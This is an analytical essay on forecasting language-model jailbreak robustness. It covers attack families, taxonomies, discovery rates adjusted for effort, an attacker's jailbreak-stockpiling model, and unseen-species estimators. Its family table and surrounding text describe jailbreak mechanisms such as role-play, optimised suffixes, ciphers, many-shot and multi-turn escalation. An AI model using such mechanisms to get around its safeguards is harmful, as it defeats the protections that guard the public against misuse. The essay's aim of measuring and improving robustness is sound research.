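# How the rate of new jailbreak families should inform estimates of adversarial robustness

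## Jailbreaks, attack families and what would count as robust

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop their models from helping with things like weapons, fraud or breaking into computer networks. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, hobbyists, academics and paid testers have kept finding jailbreaks, and developers have kept blocking the ones they learn about. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended while someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. For a language model, the main test of robustness is how well its safeguards hold against jailbreaks.

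A jailbreak changes how a request is presented to a model without changing the request's purpose. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 hazardous requests to eight models, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Whether a prompt is a jailbreak therefore depends on which system receives it and when.

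### What the safeguards do

Commercial models have several layers of safeguards. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems, check the incoming request and the outgoing answer and can block either. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Developers also monitor for patterns of misuse afterward and can ban the accounts responsible. Access rules determine who may use which model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted partners.

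Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers is therefore still some way from getting a dangerous request answered. A wider margin gives stronger protection but also blocks ordinary users more often.

Monitoring and bans still matter once a jailbreak exists. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with account bans switched off. Towards the end, developing a jailbreak that evaded every layer of defence took sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic flags. An ordinary user making the same attempts would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

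Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lack most of this protection. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that anyone with the parameters can cheaply remove the refusal training and disable the monitors, and that the developer cannot patch a copy running on someone else's computer.

### How attack, report and patch follow one another

Someone finds a jailbreak in a model that the developer hosts and reports it. The developer reproduces the jailbreak, changes the safeguards to stop it (a patch), and tests again. People then search for jailbreaks in the changed system, and the cycle repeats.

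Fable 5 went through one full cycle in about three weeks. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities in a case where its safeguards should have activated. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. The new classifier also made the model refuse harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

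Developers also run the cycle before release. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two product launches that summer, with roughly weekly meetings. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes to the product, and to others with changes to policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers.

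In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe developers that give outside researchers no way to report jailbreaks, and others whose bounty programmes impose sweeping confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Some discoveries therefore become public late or not at all, so estimates of the discovery rate based on the public record omit some jailbreaks and date others too late.

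### Prompts, techniques, families and universal jailbreaks

A prompt is one exact piece of text. A technique is a reusable way of producing prompts. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share a mechanism, so one kind of defence would address them all.

Prompts with very different wording can belong to the same jailbreak family. Suppose a restaurant's AI assistant must not reveal the recipe for the house soup. One customer asks for a play in which a retiring chef teaches her apprentice to make it. Another asks the assistant to speak as his late grandfather, who cooked there, and reminisce about making it. Both prompts present the blocked request as fiction, so they belong to one family. A filter that looked for chefs and apprentices would stop only the play, while a check on whether the answer contains the recipe would stop both.

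A new prompt is much weaker evidence about robustness than a new family. The best-known early jailbreak of ChatGPT, a role-play prompt called DAN, went through many versions because users updated it each time a new model version blocked the last one (TDWI, 2026). Grouped by mechanism, all these prompts belong to one family, or a few, that developers had not fully blocked. However, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

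Researchers do not agree on where one family ends and the next begins. Maple and colleagues sort single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assign each attack to only one mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses seven families. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which covers other attacks on language models as well as jailbreaks, has 507 entries at its finest level, and 77 of those are methods for discovering attacks rather than types of attack. An automated search tool can find jailbreaks from several families, so counting the tool as its own family mixes discovery methods with attack types. The number of new families per year means little without the scheme used to count them.

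A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. Universality is separate from a jailbreak's family, which depends on how the jailbreak works. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) contrasts getting a model to say something toxic once with having a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a real project would need. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as minor.

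### The inference, and four meanings of "unsolved"

Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at UK AISI, reports that in two years of work his team has met each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he concludes that the field is "a long way from cracking it". This is close to the central argument in the subject, which is that new attack families have followed every patch so far, so they will keep doing so and adversarial robustness will stay unsolved.

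This inference has two steps, and either can fail independently. The step from past to future discoveries assumes that many families remain undiscovered and that searching for them stays worthwhile. The step from continued discovery to "unsolved" depends on what "unsolved" means, which writers seldom specify. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for instance, calls inputs designed to make a model err "a foundational and unsolved problem" but names no level of performance that would count as a solution. The word is used in at least four senses, and the discovery rate (new families per unit of time or, better, per unit of search effort) is much more relevant to some than to others.

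The weakest reading is that some jailbreak exists. One verified example is enough to prove this, and hardly anyone disputes it for current models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three recent Anthropic models resisted most but not all automated attacks, and that the newest was the least robust. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. The rate at which researchers discover new families adds almost no evidence for this reading, because the known families would still occasionally succeed even if researchers never found another.

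On a stricter reading, "unsolved" means that a universal jailbreak exists. Finding a single procedure that passes a stated threshold on a stated set of requests would prove this, but no finite amount of testing can disprove it. When UK AISI published its trends report, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by UK AISI, had not yet produced one for Fable 5, but that someone would probably find one eventually. The rate at which new families are discovered is at best partial evidence of whether a universal jailbreak exists, because many new families yield only narrow jailbreaks and a universal one can come from recombining old techniques.

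The most useful reading in practice is that someone can find a universal jailbreak using less than a stated amount of money, expert time or computation. Anthropic adopted a standard of this kind for Fable 5 when it set out to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce". A tester can check whether a model meets such a standard by searching with a fixed budget and recording the resources used. The discovery rate can be informative here if someone has measured the effort behind it, because discoveries per year can stay flat while the effort per discovery rises steeply. UK AISI tested two models released six months apart and broke both, so a count of broken models would show no change, but the expert time needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

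Finally, "unsolved" may mean that serious harm results. Only evidence about events could settle that, such as an investigation that traces an attack to help from a jailbroken model and shows that the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere. For a single attacker the probability of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(J) × P(U given J) × P(H given J and U)

J means that the attacker obtains a working jailbreak, U that they get the help they need before the developer detects and patches the jailbreak, and H that this help lets them complete the remaining steps to serious harm. The discovery rate affects only P(J). If new families doubled P(J) while faster detection halved P(U given J), the risk from that attacker would not change. OpenAI relies on this structure in its safety case for GPT-5.6, arguing that severe harm requires a series of successful steps and that its safeguards put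 barriers throughout the series.

The last factor can also change when the model doesn't. In a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. It would have rated as severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it. There is already some evidence of misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks. These reports establish intent and some access, but not how much harm the jailbreaks added.

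### One forecast question, four answers

A forecast needs a named tester as well as a threshold, because the parties to a discovery often disagree about what it was. Within days of Fable 5's launch a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported, denied that it was a real one. The non-profit FAR.AI offers a workable basis for a question. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one. A usable question would be:

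*On June 30, 2027, will FAR.AI's leaderboard show a universal jailbreak, in at least one domain and at an estimated cost below $14,000, for the model it ranks as most secure?*

The answer was no when the leaderboard launched in July 2026. In the table, the date and the model stay the same, and only the definition of "unsolved" changes.

| What the question asks about the top-ranked model | Answer to expect | Main reason |
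|---|---|---|
| Does some jailbreak exist? | Yes, almost certainly | Developers concede it, and one example is enough |
| Does a universal jailbreak exist, at any cost? | Probably yes, though perhaps not yet found | UK AISI's record up to 2025, against the long search on Fable 5 |
| Can FAR.AI's toolkit find one for under $14,000? | More likely no than yes | Two models already met this bar, and only one has to meet it in 2027 |
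| Has a jailbreak of it led to serious harm? | The leaderboard cannot tell | The answer lies in investigations of incidents |

These answers can differ for the same model within a week. FAR.AI's launch results from late July 2026 included no universal jailbreak costing less than $14,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Both statements can be true because the leaderboard measures the cost of searching with one particular toolkit, while the article reports that a jailbreak exists.

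The question also needs to specify which version of the toolkit counts, because FAR.AI intends to keep raising its standard as attacks evolve. If the question fixes the 2026 version, families discovered later can affect the answer only through the defences developers build in response. If it uses the latest version, each new family FAR.AI adds makes the test harder, so a forecaster has to estimate how many it will add before the deadline.

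## Counting new attack families and adjusting for search effort

A discovery rate depends on the number of new families and the effort spent searching for them, and both are hard to measure. Nobody keeps an official register of jailbreaks, and most searches are never reported publicly, especially those that find nothing.

### The main families since 2022

The table lists nine families in the order they became public. Dates are for the first version that circulated, not formal publication.

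| First public report | Family | Early example | General description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Role-play | DAN | The user presents the request as fiction or gives the model a character to play. |
| Mid-2023 | Optimised suffixes | GCG | Software generates extra text that makes a refusal less likely. |
| Second half of 2023 | Ciphers and rare languages | CipherChat, MultiJail | The request arrives in a form that safety training covered thinly. |
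| Second half of 2023 | Automated rewriting | PAIR | A second AI model does the rewording that a person would otherwise do. |
| First half of 2024 | Many-shot | Many-shot jailbreaking | A very long prompt weakens the model's refusals. |
| First half of 2024 | Multi-turn escalation | Crescendo | The conversation reaches the forbidden subject over several messages. |
| Late 2024 | Attacks on agents | AgentHarm | The target is a model that uses tools, keeps a memory or works with other models. |
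| Late 2024 | Repeated sampling | Best-of-N | The attacker relies on a model's answers varying between attempts. |
| Early 2025 | Attacks on reasoning | H-CoT | The attack interferes with the reasoning a model produces before it answers. |

The date assigned to an attack family depends on whether we use first release or formal publication, and on which earlier work we count as its start. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places PAIR in the second half of 2023. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng), a survey of 43 jailbreak methods, cites it as a 2025 paper because formal publication came much later. A timeline built from citation years would therefore date automated rewriting, the family PAIR belongs to, about two years late. Zhou and colleagues also trace optimised text back to AutoPrompt, a 2020 technique for steering a language model's output,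 so anyone who dates the underlying idea would put that family before ChatGPT.

The table shows four new families in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026. This is weak evidence of a slowdown. A new technique looks like a family only once other people have built on it, so the count for the most recent period is always too low.

The single row for agents also covers a lot of recent work. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that runs to August 2026, separates attacks on an agent's planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents. It counts an instruction hidden in a web page or document as a jailbreak only if it gets the agent to break a safety policy, not if it merely diverts the agent from its task. Without that rule, the row would start in 2023, when researchers first showed that hidden instructions could hijack applications built on language models.

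### What the systematic counts found

The largest count is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), by Karthik Raghu Iyer and three colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack, except attacks on a model's training, in 932 papers from a public database of research on attacking language models. This produced 6,366 mentions. Merging variant spellings, aliases and duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, of which 1,350 were jailbreaks in the strict sense. The rest included methods for extracting private data, overloading a service and generating attacks.

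The finest level of the team's taxonomy has 507 entries, but only 401 contain an attack from the papers. The team added the other 106 for attacks it knew from elsewhere or expected to see. A coarser grid crosses four attacker goals with six categories of attack, grouped by the kind of defence they get around. Each category corresponds to a defence that would neutralise the attacks in it, which is close to the definition of a family used here. The same papers can therefore support a count of 2,521, 401 or 6.

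Iyer's team also tested how reliable the sorting was. An expert read 13 of the papers and found that Gemini had identified 76 of the 85 attacks they described. All nine misses were lesser-known attacks, which is a problem for counting new ones. When two experts classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same finest-level entry 70.4% of the time and the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time. Small changes from year to year in the number of finest-level entries may therefore be noise, while the count of grid cells is steadier.

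FAR.AI's list, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), was meant to be a representative set of accessible attacks to run against commercial models, which is a different purpose. It contains 67 techniques: 23 carry the harmful request, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the text's form or medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. The team found most of them in papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and invented a few. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The list leaves out GCG and every other method that adapts to the target's responses, because those were too expensive to run at the scale of the test.

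Timm and colleagues rewrote the public attacks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts word for word, but expected the underlying mechanisms to still work. If they are right, many patches block one prompt while others in the same family still work. A count of new working prompts would then mostly measure how fast people reword old ideas.

The MLCommons taxonomy, which has four families and seventeen mechanisms, is the best suited to measuring a rate. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, designed it for comparisons over time. The upper levels keep their meaning between versions, and each new mechanism becomes a new bottom-level category, so existing classifications never change. The number of top-level families should therefore hardly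 change, and the figure to follow is the number of new bottom-level categories.

That stability comes from a narrow scope. The taxonomy covers only attacks that fit in a single message, so it would not count multi-turn escalation, one of the main additions of 2024. It also excludes instructions that reach a model through documents or tools, and prompts that combine several mechanisms with none dominant.

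### Splitting, merging and renaming

The survey by Zhou and colleagues shows how much the rate depends on the choice of category. It covers 43 methods found in work from 2023 to 2025, or about 14 a year. Zhou and colleagues also sort the methods by the model weakness each one exploits, and they recognise only four: gaps in the training data, learned human habits, and two limits in how models process and generate text. GCG, PAIR and CipherChat were all public by the end of 2023 and together exploit all four. Counting the same attacks by weakness therefore gives four new categories in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025.

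Neither figure is a good forecast. The one based on the four weaknesses is too low, because the survey defined them after the attacks had appeared, and broadly enough to cover almost any attack. GCG and PAIR fall under the same weakness, yet GCG produces strings of nonsense that a filter can recognise, while PAIR produces ordinary prose. They need different kinds of defence, so they belong in separate families. Fourteen a year is too high, because many of the 43 methods are refinements of one another.

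Splitting has the opposite effect. Iyer's team found that the entry for altered images in its taxonomy covered 126 distinct attacks, and recommended dividing it into four. That would add three entries to the total even though nobody had discovered anything new. Anyone who revises a taxonomy midway through a series also has to reclassify the earlier years, or the revision will look like a burst of discovery.

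In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) examined the boundaries between families using a model's internal states. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, treated each paper as a family, and recorded the internal state of a small open model, Mistral-7B, as it read each prompt. Prompts from different families often produced similar states. They then retrained the model on 100 jailbreaks chosen to cover the range of these states. It refused 498 of about 2,000 attacks on one benchmark, compared with 461 after retraining on 100 jailbreaks chosen at random.

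A model may therefore process some differently worded families in partly the same way. However, the gain was modest, and the model was old and had weak safety training. The plot in which the families overlap also has only two dimensions, and prompts that are close in those two may be far apart in others. The finding is a reason to suspect that counts based on wording are too high, but it doesn't identify which families to merge.

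Renaming is a simpler source of error. The attack GCG appears under 29 names across 376 of the papers in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, and AutoDAN, another attack, appears under 11 names across 259. Counting names would give 40 attacks instead of two. The count could also keep rising for years after the original attacks, as later papers introduce their own variants of the names.

Papers also sometimes claim novelty wrongly. Iyer and colleagues reviewed 76 doubtful cases and rejected 33 of the claims, including five rediscoveries that gave no credit to the earlier work. In 16 other cases the methods were distinct and only shared a name, so merging methods by name alone would have left some discoveries out of the count.

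### Setting the count against effort

More people look for jailbreaks every year. Iyer's team published enough data to correct roughly for that, using the number of papers to measure effort. In the table below, the last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Period | Papers describing attacks | Attacks claimed as new | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3 | 11 | 3.7 |
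| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 68 | 1.6 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 101 | 1.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 142 | 1.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 183 | 235 | 1.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 259 | 1.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 259 | 357 | 1.4 |

The first row can be ignored because it rests on only three papers. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of new attacks grew about fivefold and the number of papers about sixfold, so growth in the literature accounts for the whole increase. The number of new attacks per paper fell until late 2024, then recovered slightly and has stayed nearly flat. These figures don't support the idea that attacks are getting easier to find or the idea that researchers are running out of them.

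The last row also shows why it matters to divide by the number of papers. The researchers consulted the database on April 10, 2026, so the final "half-year" covers little more than three months. Its raw count is too low to compare with earlier periods, but the shorter period doesn't affect the yield per paper in the same way.

Even so, the number of papers is a poor measure of search effort. A team that searches for six months and finds nothing seldom publishes, so the denominator contains mostly successful searches. If each new attack took ten times as much work to find, and researchers still wrote a paper whenever they found one, the yield per paper would barely change. Each entry in the table is also an individual attack that its authors called new, not a family, and most entries probably belong to families already in the table.

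Coverage is also uncertain because the database's owners do not publish their criteria for including papers. Iyer's team checked the database against the references of an independent survey and found only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers in it. All the techniques in the 18 missing papers still appeared in the taxonomy, through other papers that cited them. The corpus is therefore better evidence about which attacks exist than about how much work people have put into finding them.

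Hours of searching would be a better denominator, as long as testers also record the hours in which they find nothing. The invented numbers in the table below show what a yearly count can hide.

| Year (invented example) | New families found | Expert hours spent searching | Hours per new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 4 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 32,000 | 8,000 |

If the hours per family in the last column quadruple again in year 4, to 32,000, testers who keep their search effort at the year 3 level should expect to find about one new family. Finding four would take 128,000 hours. The count in the second column held steady because search effort grew, so forecasting four more families from that column alone assumes that effort will keep growing.

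The implications of these numbers vary by attacker. Someone with 500 hours could expect to find a new family in year 1 but would probably fail in year 3. They might still succeed with an old family that a developer had not fully blocked, in which case the falling yield of new families would overstate the improvement in security.

Some hours of search are also more productive than others. In FAR.AI's tests, attacks that one experienced red-teamer assembled were far more likely to be universal jailbreaks than random combinations of the same techniques. With automated search, an hour of computing can replace many hours of human work or none. A usable record would therefore list expert hours and computing hours separately, along with the kind of access the testers had and the number of families they found.

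### Attacks that stay out of the record

The reporting gaps that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe also keep discoveries out of public counts. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's confidentiality agreement for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

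Legal risk discourages some researchers from reporting jailbreaks or even looking for them. Searching for harmful outputs breaks developers' terms of use, and the legal protections that companies offer security researchers may not cover it. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, mostly by criteria they don't publish, and a confirmed universal jailbreak is bad publicity.

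These obstacles vary by subject and over time, which makes them harder to correct for. After the government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company. If public reports of cyber jailbreaks now outnumber reports of biological ones, the reason may be the channel rather than a difference in safeguards. A rise in reports just after such a channel opens may consist of attacks that people had known about for months.

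Some researchers withhold details for good reasons. Maple and colleagues do not reveal which attacks their MLCommons benchmark uses within each category, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly so that developers can't train their models on the test. Authorised auditors can inspect the full set, but outsiders can't check whether a "new" attack was already in it.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence about what the private record contains. It used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bounty programme or at the British and American government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers, a family that has been public since 2023, and some combined several older techniques. If the collection is typical, counting unpublished jailbreaks would add many working attacks but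 far fewer families. It may not be typical, because the study used only jailbreaks that could be applied from a fixed template, and ciphers are well suited to that.

### When an attacker would save a jailbreak

Other jailbreaks stay hidden because whoever found them is waiting to use them. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of this decision, in which an attacker has one working jailbreak and can use it now or keep it for a more capable model. While the attacker waits, the developer may improve the safeguards, someone else may find and report the same jailbreak, or the jailbreak may not work on the next model. If it does still work, the attacker can do more with it than they could have done earlier.

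Let h be the half-life of the jailbreak in months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. Let T be the number of months in which AI capability doubles, and d the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works after d months is 2^(−d/h). The model sets the value of using it today at 1 and adds 1 for each doubling of capability, so that after d months the value is 1 + d/T. The expected value of waiting is the product:

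U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/T)

At the best delay the two effects balance. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives 1 + d/T = h/(T ln 2), and solving for d gives

best delay = max(0, h/ln 2 − T)

where the maximum is there because nobody can wait a negative time.

The essay sets T to 4.3 months, a doubling time from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and, if it does, is worth about four times as much as at the start, so waiting raises its expected value by about 90%. If the half-life is below T ln 2, or about 3 months, the attacker does best to act at once. Using METR's newer doubling time of about 3.6 months, from November 2026, lengthens the 13-month delay by less than a month. The half-life matters more, since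 each extra month of half-life adds about 1.4 months to the delay.

Nobody has measured that half-life. The essay cites an estimate that secret flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years before disclosure. A half-life of five years would imply a delay of almost seven years, which is hard to believe for products that developers replace several times a year. The Fable 5 episode suggests a much shorter half-life, since Anthropic had a patch in place less than three weeks after the government acted. But that jailbreak had been reported, and developers get no report of a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret. The half-life of a secret jailbreak depends on how often other people find it and whether it still works on new models. Both depend on how quickly safeguards improve, so a forecaster has to assume something about robustness before using the model.

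The best delay of 13 months also depends on the assumption that value rises by a fixed amount each time capability doubles. If value doubled each time instead, with a half-life of 12 months, the expected value would grow forever and the attacker would never act. If value stopped growing after one doubling, because the model could by then do everything the attacker wanted, the best delay would be 4.3 months.

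Attackers may also be less patient than those in the model, for example because they need money or expect to be arrested. If an attacker has a 50% chance of no longer operating within 12 months, independently of what happens to the jailbreak, the combined half-life is 6 months and the best delay falls from 13 months to a little over 4.

The model also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. If the developer would not notice, the attacker could use it today and again next year. An attacker therefore has reason to save a jailbreak only when using it is likely to get it patched. Better monitoring could reduce the number of jailbreaks in the public record both by stopping some attackers and by persuading others to wait.

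None of this can be tested against a real stockpile, because none has been documented. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups keep one, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish their findings on the social network X. People who want recognition have no reason to wait, so they are probably overrepresented in the public record. The model describes when a patient attacker would act but gives no estimate of how many such attackers exist. Still, it gives forecasters a reason to allow for more hidden attacks than the record implies, and to expect some of them to surface together when a much more capable AI model comes out.

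### Which way each bias pushes

Most classification errors can be corrected, because Iyer and colleagues released their attack records and code, so anyone can regroup the attacks and count again. Regrouping can't recover discoveries that were kept secret, so a forecaster can only widen the range, mostly upward, to allow for them.

| Source of bias | Effect on the estimated discovery rate | What a forecaster can do |
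|---|---|---|
| Counting new names or prompts as new attacks | Too high | Merge aliases and group by mechanism |
| Splitting a family partway through the series | Too high afterwards | Reclassify the earlier years too |
| Merging attacks that need different defences | Too low | Ask whether one kind of defence would address them all |
| Leaving out multi-turn attacks and agents | Too low | State the scope and forecast only within it |
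| Ignoring growth in the number of searchers | Too high as a guide to how easy discovery is | Divide by effort |
| Using papers as the measure of effort | Too high, since failed searches go unpublished | Use logged hours, including fruitless ones |
| Dating attacks by formal publication | Too low for recent years | Use the first public version |
| Missing channels, confidentiality and legal risk | Too low | Ask developers for totals by family |
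| Opening a new reporting channel | Too high for a while | Compare periods with the same channels |
| Attackers saving their jailbreaks | Too low, then too high after a major model release | Widen the range and average over several releases |

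## What past discoveries say about attacks not yet found

A discovery rate, however carefully corrected, describes attacks that people have already found. To infer anything about undiscovered attacks, we have to assume something about how they relate to the known ones. Statisticians have several standard methods for this, each based on a different assumption.

### Will the next system break?

The simplest method needs only a tally. If testers have tried n systems and broken s of them, Laplace's rule of succession gives

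P(testers break the next system) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula treats every long-run success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the first test. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If testers have broken 30 systems out of 30, the formula gives a probability of 31/32, or about 97%, that they will break the next one.

Predictions about a long series of systems are much weaker. If testers have broken all n systems so far, the same assumptions give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that they will break all of the next m. If they have broken all 30 of 30, the probability that they will break all of the next ten is 31/41, or 76%. For the next 31 it is 50%, so there is an even chance that at least one of those systems will hold, even if attackers and defenders stay the same.

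The rule fails if the next system doesn't resemble the earlier ones. It also counts every broken system the same, so it doesn't reflect increases in the effort needed to break a system, such as the one UK AISI measured between two models. It works best when testers have the same budget for every system.

The answer also depends on which systems a forecaster counts. Suppose only four of the 30 had classifiers on both requests and answers, and the next system has them too. The relevant record may then be four out of four, which gives 5/6, or 83%. If nobody has tested the next system's kind of safeguard, the record is empty and the rule gives 1/2, which is just its starting assumption. A forecaster can't tell from the tally which group to use. Systems from one developer also often share safeguards, so 30 systems may amount to far fewer independent trials.

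### How much another new family should change a forecast

Each new attack family looks like further evidence that robustness will stay unsolved. Bayes' theorem shows how much it is worth. Take two hypotheses: that robustness will stay unsolved, and that it is on its way to being solved in practice, meaning that a universal jailbreak will soon cost more than almost any attacker can pay. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if unsolved)/P(evidence if on its way to solved)

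Suppose the probability that someone finds a new family this year is 0.99 on the first hypothesis ("unsolved") and 0.95 on the second. The 0.95 is high because many people are searching, and because a family counts as new even if it takes great effort to use and yields only narrow jailbreaks. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, so a forecaster who began at 0.50 for "unsolved" should move only to 0.51 after a new family appears.

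Five such years in a row would move the forecaster's estimate only to 0.55, and ten years to 0.60. These figures assume that each year is independent evidence. If the same large research community produces a new family every year for the same reasons, the later years add less evidence.

The table applies the formula to other observations, again with invented probabilities and a starting point of 0.50.

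| Observed during the year (invented example) | Probability if unsolved | Probability if on its way to solved | New probability of "unsolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one new family | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| No new family | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Cost to break the best system rises at least tenfold | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Cost rises less than that, or falls | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

A year with no new family would be strong evidence, but it is unlikely under both hypotheses, so forecasters can't count on seeing one. Measuring the effort needed to break a model is more useful because the two hypotheses predict different values for it, so either result would change the forecast a lot.

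The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the probabilities. A forecaster who thinks new families would start to dry up as robustness improved might replace 0.95 with 0.50, and the first row would then give 0.66 instead of 0.51. Two people can therefore agree on the whole record of jailbreaks and still disagree about what it shows, because they disagree about how likely new families would be if defenders were winning. Writing down both probabilities before the year begins makes that disagreement visible and stops anyone from adjusting them afterwards.

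### Estimating unseen families from the rare ones

Ecologists who survey a rainforest catch some species hundreds of times and others only once. The rare catches give them most of their information about how many species they missed. A species caught once could easily have been missed, so if there are many such species, others probably were missed. The same reasoning could be applied to jailbreaks by treating each report as a catch and each attack family as a species.

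The Good–Turing estimator, which dates from Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next catch is a new species:

P(next report is from a new family) ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of reports and f₁ is the number of families that appear in exactly one report. If we remove one report from the collection, its family will be missing from the rest only if that report was the family's sole example. A fraction f₁/n of the reports would therefore have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

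In an invented collection of 200 reports covering 40 families, 12 families appear once and 6 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report reveals a new family is 12/200, or 6%, which is about one report in 17. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) calls the estimator a standard tool and cites a proof that it always performs nearly as well as an estimator given advance information about the true probabilities.

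A second estimator, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of families. With S families seen so far and f₂ of them seen exactly twice, it is

total families ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

In the example, Chao1 gives 40 + 144/12 = 52 families, so at least 12 remain unseen. This is only a minimum because any number of extremely rare families could exist without appearing in 200 reports. The 12 missing families would make up 23% of the 52 but account for only about 6% of new reports, so a list of attacks can be far from complete and still cover most of what people currently use.

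A related formula predicts how many of the missing families the next m reports will reveal. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen families,

new families in the next m reports ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f₀ + f₁))^m]

If 12 families remain undiscovered (f₀ = 12), another 200 reports should reveal seven or eight of them, and the chance that the next report describes a new family should fall from 6% to about 2%. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

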